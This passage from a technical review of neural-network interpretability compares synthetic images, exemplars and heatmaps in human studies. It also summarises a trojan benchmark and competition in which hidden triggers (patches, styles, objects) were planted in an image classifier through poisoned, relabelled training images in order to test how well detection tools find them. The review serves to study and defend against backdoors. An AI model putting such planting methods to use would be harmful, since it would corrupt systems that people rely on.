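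Poor settings are less likely to explain the synthetic images' weaker results here than in earlier work. The 2017 recipe had suited GoogLeNet, so the researchers adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each unit. They also required every set of synthetic images to excite the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs. Synthetic images gave clearly better results for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but exemplars were far more helpful even for the adversarially trained network.

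All of these scores come from test photographs that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP's method, using less extreme photographs and the same references. The mildest change was to take the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile, where only 1% of photographs activate the unit more. Accuracy with synthetic images dropped almost to chance. Accuracy with exemplars also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

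Even when shown exemplars, people who had learned what a unit responds to most strongly were much worse at predicting its response to photographs ranked only slightly lower. The theorem on activation maxima gave reason to expect this only in the worst case, but this experiment found it in trained units with ordinary photographs.

One objection is that a unit may respond to different content at different activation levels, in which case the references would show the wrong content. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found one smooth peak, with no separate cluster of strong responses, which they took as a sign that the unit behaves similarly throughout. But content can change gradually within a smooth distribution, as Oikarinen and Weng found in a ResNet-50 channel. If that is common, the fall in accuracy is partly due to changes in what units respond to, and not only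 to limits on what people can learn from pictures. Either way, the lower accuracy limits how well a researcher can predict a unit's behaviour.

The units that were easiest to predict with extreme photographs were not reliably the easiest with other photographs. Scores from the easy version of the task, which uses extreme photographs, are therefore a poor way to identify units that people understand well.

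### Choosing by elimination

Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph, and couldn't explain how they had done it. Some participants said that if one of the two photographs obviously belonged with the low-activation references, they chose the other.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well this strategy can work. They kept the low-activation photographs but replaced the nine exemplars with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These replacements give almost no information about what excites the unit, so a participant who relied on them would do no better than guessing. In the paper's example, it is easy to conclude from the low-activation photographs that the unit doesn't detect corn, but hard to say what it does detect.

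Participants were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people). Both figures are significantly above 50%. The baseline therefore differs between networks, and a raw score reflects both how well people understand a unit and how easily they can rule out the wrong answer.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, ViT-B/32 comes out ahead, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

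Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, however. Suppose participants can solve a share $g$ of the trials by elimination and guess in the rest of the control. Their accuracy in the control is then

$$c=g+\tfrac12(1-g)$$

so $g$ is 20% for ResNet-50 and about 7% for ViT-B/32. If elimination solved the same trials in the original experiment, people must have been right in about 79% of the remaining trials for ResNet-50 and 78% for ViT-B/32. On this calculation the two networks are practically equal. The safest reading is that the 2023 data can't rank networks that are only a few points apart.

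The comparison of synthetic images with photographs uses the same units in the same network, but the low-activation references differ too. A participant who sees several photographs of corn among the low-activation references can easily rule out a test photograph of corn, whereas a synthetic image made to lower the activation may resemble nothing in particular. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so the corresponding baseline for synthetic references is unknown. If ruling out images this way added ten percentage points with photographs and nothing with synthetic images, it could account for the whole difference between 82% and 92%.

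The condition with a single reference image addresses most of this worry. Participants saw one image that strongly activated the channel and no low-activation images, so they could not answer by elimination. They were still right more often with a photograph (73%) than with a synthetic image (64%). The margins of error (four and five points) just meet, but every participant worked with both kinds of image, which makes the comparison more sensitive than the margins suggest. Participants also did better with photographs when they saw nine high-activation images and no low-activation ones.

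So elimination can't explain why photographs work better, although it may increase their lead. In the second experiment, that lead was 9 points with one reference and 19 points with the full set of 18. Some of the increase probably comes from seeing more examples of what excites the channel, and some may come from seeing what doesn't, but the experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Do exemplars win because the test images are photographs?

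Exemplars may also have an advantage because they resemble the right answer. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, the exemplars and the strong test photograph all came from the 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that activate a channel most. Photographs ranked so closely may share a background or a kind of scene as well as the content the channel responds to. A participant who wrongly thinks that channel 12 responds to lawns would still pick the dog on a lawn and be marked correct.

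Borowski and colleagues anticipate the objection. They reply that the test should use natural images because researchers mainly want to know how units behave on those. They add that synthetic images are supposed to be more precise because they aren't limited to what photographs contain, and that this precision, if real, should have helped participants.

I find the reply convincing for predicting which ordinary photographs will excite a unit, but less so for explaining why they excite it. A guess based on the lawn scores the same as one based on the fur as long as the two appear together.

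The experiment with covered photographs helps to separate these aims. Its test images were photographs apart from the square, yet exemplars had no advantage, so natural test images are not enough to produce one. A likely reason is that both copies showed the same scene, so the general resemblance between photographs no longer helped. But the scores were so close together that the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

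The test in *Feature Accentuation* points the same way. It also used two similar photographs, and exemplars raised accuracy only slightly.

Direct matching of object classes doesn't seem to fully explain people's predictions. In the covered-photograph experiment, few references had the same class label as the test photograph. The 18 channels were among the 45 in the original experiment, so this is some evidence about that experiment too. But the class labels don't show whether two images share a lawn, colour or viewpoint.

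Synthetic images are also at a disadvantage because they typically excite a channel about ten times as strongly as the best photographs do, so they may show content that matters only at activation levels no photograph reaches. Borowski and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by stopping the optimisation when the activation matched that of a photograph, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

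A better test would use photographs that separate features that usually appear together. For channel 12, participants could choose between a sheepskin rug on a wooden floor and a hairless dog on a lawn. Someone who had learned to look for lawns or dogs would choose the wrong photograph.

### Clicking on a region and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants saw a unit's synthetic image, made with MACO, along with nine exemplars and a RISE map for each. In one task, participants then clicked where they thought the unit's content appeared in a new photograph. In the other, they wrote a short description of the content and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Neither task included a wrong photograph that participants could rule out.

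The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the last representation of six vision transformers and used the autoencoders' directions as units. Two of the transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained to classify labelled photographs. The other four were the foundation models DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. To compare similar units in each network, the researchers picked 559 photographs from different categories and took the three directions that contributed most to each photograph's classification. This gave 545 to 1,305 directions per network.

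To score a click, they made a RISE map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one the participant clicked, and $p_\mu$ the share with a lower value than the map's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu}&\text{if }p<p_\mu\\[6pt]0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average heat always scores 0.5. If 80% of the pixels are cooler than that, a click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the map scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20, or about 0.88.

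A participant who clicks at random has an expected score of $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of the map's pixels that are below average. This equals 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, only when half the pixels are below average. If 80% are, it falls to 0.35. Maps with a small bright area have more pixels below average, so random clicks score lower on them, which puts networks with concentrated maps at a disadvantage. Those networks still did best, so a correction would probably widen their lead.

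The descriptions have two scores. Plausibility is the average similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and small crops around the hottest point of each exemplar. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same direction, measured with a language model that compares sentences. About 13,400 responses from 377 people remained after quality checks. The table gives the median for each network, with clicks on a scale from 0 to 100.

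| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models are about the size of ViT-B but did worse than it on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are larger than they look because the scores span a narrow range. A description of one direction compared with the exemplars of another scores 0.19 on average, and no description scored above 0.35.

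The experiment doesn't show which of the three outputs helped. Every participant saw the synthetic image, the exemplars and the heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the scores whether people combined all three or ignored the synthetic image. The heatmaps may have been especially useful for clicking, because they showed where the content was in nine other photographs and the researchers used the same kind of map to mark the answer.

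A RISE map is also only an estimate of where the content is, so Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with HSIC, another method that changes the input and records the effect. Every score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence that ViT-B scores highest is therefore stronger than the evidence that networks trained on labels generally beat foundation models.

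The researchers also did not repeat their own control with the clicking task. A participant who knows nothing about a direction can still click on the main object, much as the simple rule in the covered-photograph experiment favoured the copy that showed more of that object. Clicking there would often work in this study, because the directions contributed to classifying an object. It would work less well for a network whose directions respond to the background, so the clicking task's baseline could also vary between networks.

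The units depend partly on the autoencoder. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, about half of the directions for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in it, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the unmatched directions changed each network's click score by about three points at most.

Of the properties Colin and colleagues tested, the best predictor of higher scores was how concentrated a network's heatmaps were, with rank correlations of 0.91 for clicks, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. This may be because a small bright area gives people something definite to look at. However, the 2023 study tested a similar idea on individual units and found no reliable link between a localised peak of activation and people's accuracy. Both results can be true, because one compares whole networks, the other compares units, and the tasks differ.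 But with six networks, anything else that distinguishes ViT-B from DINOv2 and SigLIP could produce the same correlation.

The small number of networks matters even more for a negative result. Colin and colleagues describe a network's performance at classifying or segmenting images as largely independent of how well people understand its units. None of the correlations was significant, but the correlation between segmentation and plausibility was −0.77 (p = 0.072), and six networks are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. Better performance didn't bring better understanding in these networks, but the data can't settle whether it made their units harder to understand.

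### Confidence and accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Overall, confidence was weakly correlated with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Some participants were confident in descriptions that fitted the exemplars badly, and others were unsure about descriptions that fitted well.

In the 2023 study, confident answers based on exemplars were more often correct than unconfident ones for almost every network. With synthetic images, this was true of two networks at most. A researcher who feels sure of a prediction therefore has less reason to trust it when it is based on a synthetic image than when it is based on exemplars.

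Studies that ask people only whether a unit seems interpretable don't test whether people interpret it correctly. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" and added a brief explanation, without knowing whether they were looking at a single neuron or a direction from a sparse autoencoder. They rated the directions higher in every layer, and so did 16 people from outside the field. Because the comparison was blind, a preference for the newer method can't explain the ratings, but a direction can still look clear and mislead people, as many of DINOv2's did.

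Plausibility scores don't penalize descriptions for being too general, a weakness Oikarinen and colleagues found in other scores based only on exemplars. Using small crops helps with a different problem by rewarding people who name the relevant detail, such as a stingray's bulging eyes, over those who name only the main object.

### Computers in place of participants

Human experiments can cover only a small part of a network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in their 2023 experiment would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures. They also tried two simple measures, how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image and how rarely the unit activates across images, but neither was useful for predicting people's accuracy.

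In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel got better results by replacing human participants with a calculation of how similar pairs of images look. Colin and colleagues report that the measure's scores correlate with people's. It also showed that the differences between networks came mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret, rather than a general shift across all units. A human experiment on 80 or so units per network could easily miss most of that minority.

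If a measure of visual similarity can predict how well people do at the task, people may also be relying on similarity, and may not need to work out what a unit responds to. A unit would then get a high score whenever its top photographs look alike, as those of random directions often do.

Automatic judges can also replace people in the description task, and Colin and colleagues already use CLIP to mark the answers. When they marked the same descriptions with six other models, the scores for individual descriptions correlated with CLIP's at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and SigLIP ranked last each time. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is a quirk of one judge. However, all the judges learned from images paired with text, so they could all score descriptions of commonly written-about content too high and correct descriptions of unusual textures or shapes too low.

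## Which outputs help people find a planted fault?

A planted fault has a known cause, so researchers can test whether an output leads people to it. Suppose a researcher pastes a green star onto some of the small network's training photographs of aeroplanes and relabels those photographs "dog". If the trained network then classifies any aeroplane with a star as a dog, the researcher knows why. In the prediction experiments, by contrast, researchers knew how strongly each photograph activated a unit, but not why. If a participant says that channel 12 responds to fur, nobody can mark the answer right or wrong with certainty, because nobody specified what the channel should detect.

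Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They call such a fault a trojan and the feature that sets it off a trigger.

### Twelve hidden triggers

The researchers started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To plant the faults, they altered a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more passes through the set. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. They used twelve triggers, four of each of three types.

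| Type | Example | How the researchers planted it | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | They pasted the patch onto 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label | 92–98% |
| Style | The look of jellybeans makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | They redrew 1 in 3,000 images in the style and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Object | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | They relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images, choosing ones that already contained the object | 31–43% |

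Half of the patches and styles each work on only one class of photograph. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. To plant these triggers, the researchers also added them to photographs of other classes without changing the labels, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class.

### Heatmaps against an edge detector

A heatmap needs an image that contains the trigger, so Casper and colleagues assumed the user already had such images. They used the four patches, whose exact location they knew, and used 16 attribution methods to make heatmaps of 100 photographs. They calculated the correlation between each heatmap and a mask with the value 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector, which ignores the network.

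Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but the remaining ten, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, were not. The researchers tested a second classifier, VGG-19, with the same patches.

The correlation is a strict measure. Suppose a heatmap of a 224 by 224 image marks only a quarter of a 64 by 64 trigger patch, such as the eyes and mouth of the smiley face. Every marked pixel is on the trigger, but the correlation is only about 0.48. A person might still find the fault easily with such a map. Casper and colleagues didn't show the heatmaps to participants, so their result measures how well the maps match the trigger's location, not how well people can use them. On the project page, they add that a weak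 result here doesn't necessarily make a method useless.

### Nine ways to synthesise a trigger

The main experiment tested tools that need no example of the trigger. The user gives the tool the network and the class the fault affects, such as "bullfrog", and the tool produces images that might reveal the cause.

Four of the nine tools use activation maximisation. Two follow the 2017 recipe, and two replace its wave patterns with a small pattern-producing network that draws the image. In each pair, one tool maximises the affected class's score and the other visualises the ten units in the second-to-last layer that raise this score most.

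The other methods look for something that changes the network's answer when added to other photographs. TABOR optimises a pattern with penalties on its size, and the adversarial patch method optimises the pixels of a patch directly. Two more methods use an image generator to draw the patch. One adjusts the generator's activations, and the other retrains its weights. SNAFUE starts with such patches but shows the user real images. It searches about 250,000 small images for those that produce activations most similar to those from the synthetic patches, then keeps the ten that best fool the network.

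For each tool, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The averages below for each type are calculated from the published rates for individual triggers.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| 2017 recipe, ten units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| 2017 recipe, affected class | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
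| Pattern network, ten units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Pattern network, affected class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images from all nine tools | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People who saw images from the 2017 recipe did no better than guessing. They answered correctly about three times as often with images from the pattern network, even though both methods visualised the same class scores. The way a tool constrains its images therefore strongly affects whether people can find the fault. Some of the recipe's runs on single units produced only grey images, so better settings might raise its score.

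Visualising the affected class worked better than visualising ten units that contribute to it, at least with the pattern network. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through many units together, and that pictures of single units mostly show things unrelated to the fault.

Generators did well here, despite the objection that they add content. The benchmark probably favours them, because the researchers chose triggers that the general public would recognise, and a generator trained on photographs tends to produce recognisable things.

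Results varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With the retrained generator, everyone identified the sandwich but only 1% identified the fork. With the other generator method, 98% identified the fork. If people had seen only the best tool's images for each trigger, they would have been right about 72% of the time, compared with 49% when they saw the images from all nine tools. The 72% is somewhat optimistic because it relies on choosing the best tool for each trigger after seeing the results. Still, the full set often included a useful image that people couldn't pick out from the misleading ones.

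None of the tools revealed the styles. TABOR scored 45% for jellybeans, but its images were essentially noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise merely looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. Participants chose between words when the fault involved an object and between pictures when it involved a patch or style, so better images may not fully explain the higher scores for objects.

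The researchers also had CLIP answer the questions. Its average confidence in the correct option was no higher than 21% with any tool, so they recommend using human participants for now.

### The 2024 competition

The same group then invited others to beat the 49% record. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four leading entries, which MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the official results page, ranks in this order:

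1. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator. Its training penalises patches that resemble the affected class. They also compared the faulty network's predictions with those of a normal one, because a planted fault can make a network confuse the affected class with things that look like the trigger.
2. Moore and colleagues synthesised a rough trigger, had CLIP describe it in words, and used the description to redraw it with a diffusion model. Their images were the most realistic.
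3. Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, gives words instead of images.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow maximised the affected class with very weak assumptions about natural images. They found that raising the class score tended to bring out the class's ordinary features and obscure the trigger, so they changed the objective, which only partly solved the problem.

TextCAVs adapts TCAV, the concept test described earlier, so that it needs no example images. A linear layer converts CLIP's summary of a word such as "spoon" into a direction $v$ in the network's activations. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the word is then

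$$S_k(v)=v\cdot\nabla_h s_k(h)$$

where $h$ is the representation and $s_k$ is the class score. A high value means that moving the representation towards "spoon" would raise the score. To remove words that belong with the class anyway, Nicolson ranked them by how much more sensitive the faulty network was than an ordinary one.

A second challenge gave no list of options, which made it harder in one respect. The organisers had planted four more objects and kept them secret: a spoon that makes the network label an image "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". Yun and colleagues identified all four, as did Nicolson. Two other entries found three, and Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, found only the spoon. Entrants could use any means, so these results reflect their skill as well as their tools. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents its method's success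 as evidence that the method could help people debug networks interactively, by testing words as they think of them.

Some of the wrong guesses are informative. Nguyen guessed a barrel for "drum" and boxing gloves for "punching bag". A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so the network may have learned these associations from ordinary photographs. The guesses were wrong only because the question was about the planted fault.

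Both methods that found all four triggers can use a normal version of the network. Someone looking for a fault that arose in ordinary training usually has no such version, because any network trained on the same photographs could have the same fault.

### A cue that the user doesn't suspect

Many real faults come from the training data. For example, a hospital may stamp its X-rays with a tag, and a network may learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether users can discover such a cue without being told about it.

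The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes changed its answer to the affected class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

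The heatmaps were compared using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and far less than 0.1 for two random ones. The table shows the range of averages across the three tasks for the hospital tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
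| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Faulty and normal networks on untagged images | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

The methods can highlight a visible cue if the user supplies images that contain it (first row). A highlighted cue is weak evidence of a fault, however, because the heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it (last row). Guided backpropagation marked the tag best and usually gave the most false alarms, which fits its failure in the random-weights test. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

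Adebayo and colleagues infer from the middle row that heatmaps of untagged images wouldn't alert a user. The numbers alone don't establish this. By the paper's own rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ for three of the methods. But a user normally has only one network, and so has no second map to compare, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

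They also tested TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the user tested for those concepts. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the user tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the faulty and normal networks gave similar results. More of the top-ranked training images contained the cue when the network was faulty, but the user had to start from an image that also contained it.

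Two hundred people then judged dog-breed networks using these outputs. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible cues and did not warn the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
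|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no output led participants to reject the faulty network. Heatmaps and TCAV scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. They may have raised some doubt, but influential images lowered the normal network's rating just as much. With a warning, only participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty network.

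Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 for similarity between a faulty and a normal network. They proposed training a classifier to predict from one output whether it came from a faulty network. For each of three cues in simple drawings of shapes, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on outputs from 70 of each and tested it on outputs from the rest, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

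Even when the drawing didn't contain the cue, the classifier was right 84–90% of the time with heatmaps of the affected class and 59–69% with heatmaps of other classes. With influential training images, it was right 88–94% of the time for the affected class and 71–86% for other classes. The outputs therefore contained evidence of the fault that people would often be unable to see. However, the classifier had learned from many networks with the same cue, so someone had to know the cue to train it. Its answer also doesn't identify the cue.

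### Does the trigger have to be in the user's data?

Casper and colleagues argue that heatmaps and other dataset-based methods can't reveal a trigger that isn't in the dataset, but that synthesis can construct one.

The benchmark supports the claim about synthesis for patch and object triggers. For each of these eight triggers, at least one tool let at least 69% of participants choose correctly, even though no tool started from an image known to contain the trigger. But the tools did not reveal the style triggers, and the 2017 recipe, the most familiar kind of synthesis, revealed almost nothing. Synthesis can find a missing trigger only if the search reaches it and produces something a person would recognise.

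A method can also fail when its data contains the trigger. Most heatmaps did no better than the edge detector on images that contained the trigger. When Casper and colleagues added the four patches to SNAFUE's collection of real images, SNAFUE ranked the correct patch in its top ten for only two of the four.

The argument also depends on which data the user has. The planted triggers and the hospital tags were all in the training set. Someone with access to that set could look at the images that most raise the "bullfrog" score and might well find smiley faces among the frogs. Neither study tested ordinary exemplars, and neither compared heatmaps with synthetic images using the same people and the same fault. The results therefore don't rank exemplars, heatmaps and synthesis.

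### Planted faults and natural ones

Casper and colleagues consider the objects their most realistic triggers, because a network learns to link forks with cicadas in much the same way as it learns to link forks with food. But they warn that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because networks tend to learn them very strongly.

Their experiments with SNAFUE on an unaltered ResNet-18 showed that pictures of cats could make the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and that pictures of young children could make it mistake a bicycle built for two for a tricycle. Such faults were common between classes that the network already tended to confuse, but rare between unrelated ones. Of 1,000 real images chosen to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one worked on at least half of the photographs. The planted smiley face, by contrast, makes the altered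 network classify almost any photograph as a bullfrog.

Planted faults are also easy to notice. The researchers chose the affected classes at random, so a fork looks out of place among images meant to explain "cicada". But if the small network's "dog" score depends on grass, a synthetic image of a dog on grass looks normal, and a user may miss the fault even though the image shows it.

SNAFUE can also run without a person until the final interpretation, and Casper and colleagues tried to automate that step too. One model captioned each image in a set, and a 2023 version of ChatGPT summarised the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For a set of black-and-white objects that made the network predict "killer whale", the summary mentioned birds but not their colours. For a set with parallel lines, it reported no common theme. Current models would probably write better summaries,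 but the captions could still omit the relevant property.

People also had trouble with some sets. One set of images made the network mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of dog. Several of the images showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the researchers couldn't tell by looking which of these caused the mistake.

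## How can one tell whether the network uses what an output shows?

Casper and colleagues knew that their altered network used the smiley face because pasting it onto other photographs changed the network's answer to "bullfrog". Researchers have no such proof for features that arise in ordinary training. They can produce synthetic images, exemplars, activation maps and probe accuracies without running the later layers, so these outputs would be the same even if those layers ignored the unit. An attribution map for a class score does take the later layers into account, but it is only an estimate.

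### Information that the task did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether a network retains properties that its task doesn't need in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). The task was to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They took a large dataset of sentence pairs, kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and trained networks on them. Tense couldn't help with the task because it never varied. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

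They then froze each network and trained a small multilayer probe on new sentences in which the property did vary. The words that revealed the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising those words. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges cover four network designs.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property constant in training | Probe accuracy, property varied in training |
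|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 78–83% | 80–83% |
| Number of the subject | 76–80% | 77–82% |
| Number of the object | 72–75% | 73–76% |

Much of this information came from the networks' starting word representations, which other researchers had trained on other text. When those representations started with random values instead, accuracy fell to 61–71%, but it was still about the same whether or not the property had varied.

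Some variation in tense probably remained despite the control, because the researchers sorted the sentences automatically and their procedure agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 88–89% of the time. They avoided this problem with an artificial task in which networks had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probe's accuracy was lower for networks with smaller representations, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain details incidentally.

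A probe can decode a property from a network even if that property did not help the network learn its task. Finding out whether the output depends on the property requires an intervention.

### Switching off a labelled unit

Suppose a researcher labels a channel "snow" based on its exemplars and activation maps. The simplest intervention is to ablate the channel by setting it to zero, as Oikarinen and Weng did, and then measure accuracy again.

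Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this for the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they measured how accurately the network could tell it from all the others, a test on which guessing would score 50%. The four channels that mattered most for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Switching off all four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%). When the researchers instead switched off the other 492 channels, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy but could recognise almost nothing else.

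They ranked the channels on training photographs and measured the damage from removing them on different photographs, so lucky choices can't explain the result. But they chose the channels by how much damage removing them did, and looked at the labels afterwards. The result is therefore good evidence that the network recognises ski resorts partly through channels for snow and mountains, but weaker evidence that any channel labelled "snow" will matter for ski resorts.

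In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units labelled "tree" in a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had earlier reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe:

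$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit active only on dogs scores 1, and its exemplars would be easy to label. But in image classifiers, switching off highly selective channels did no more damage than switching off unselective ones. In one set of networks, it did less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and damage.

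Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that the two findings are compatible. When they switched off a channel that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so Morcos and colleagues, who measured overall performance, would hardly have seen it. Across the network, switching off more class-selective channels reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. How well a channel matched a labelled concept also predicted the drop in the worst-affected class, though less strongly.

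### Redundancy and unusual activations

Ablation can make an important unit look unimportant if another unit has the same effect. Suppose the "dog" score for a photograph is 3 points ahead of the next class, and channels 12 and 30 both respond to fur and each contribute 2 points to that lead. Switching off either channel leaves "dog" 1 point ahead, so the answer stays the same. Switching off both puts it 1 point behind. A researcher who tested the channels one at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither mattered.

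*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selective units may disagree because they rely on single-unit ablation, which can mislead partly because units can be redundant. Removing units in groups helps. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the five most important channels for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and with ten channels it fell by more than 40. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference. Measuring class scores as well as accuracy also helps, because the scores in the example above would have changed straight away.

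Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. The later layers learned their weights with the unit present, so replacing its output with a value they have rarely received may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the unit's content. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablating a unit after training can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero. One likely reason is that a unit with a narrow preference is at zero for most photographs, so hardly any photograph produces its average activation. A safer replacement is the unit's activation for another photograph.

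### Removing what a probe detects

The information that a probe detects is usually spread over many units, so there is no single unit to switch off. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove directions instead. They train a linear probe for a property and delete the part of the representation that it depends on. If the probe uses one direction $w$ of length 1, the new representation is

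$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

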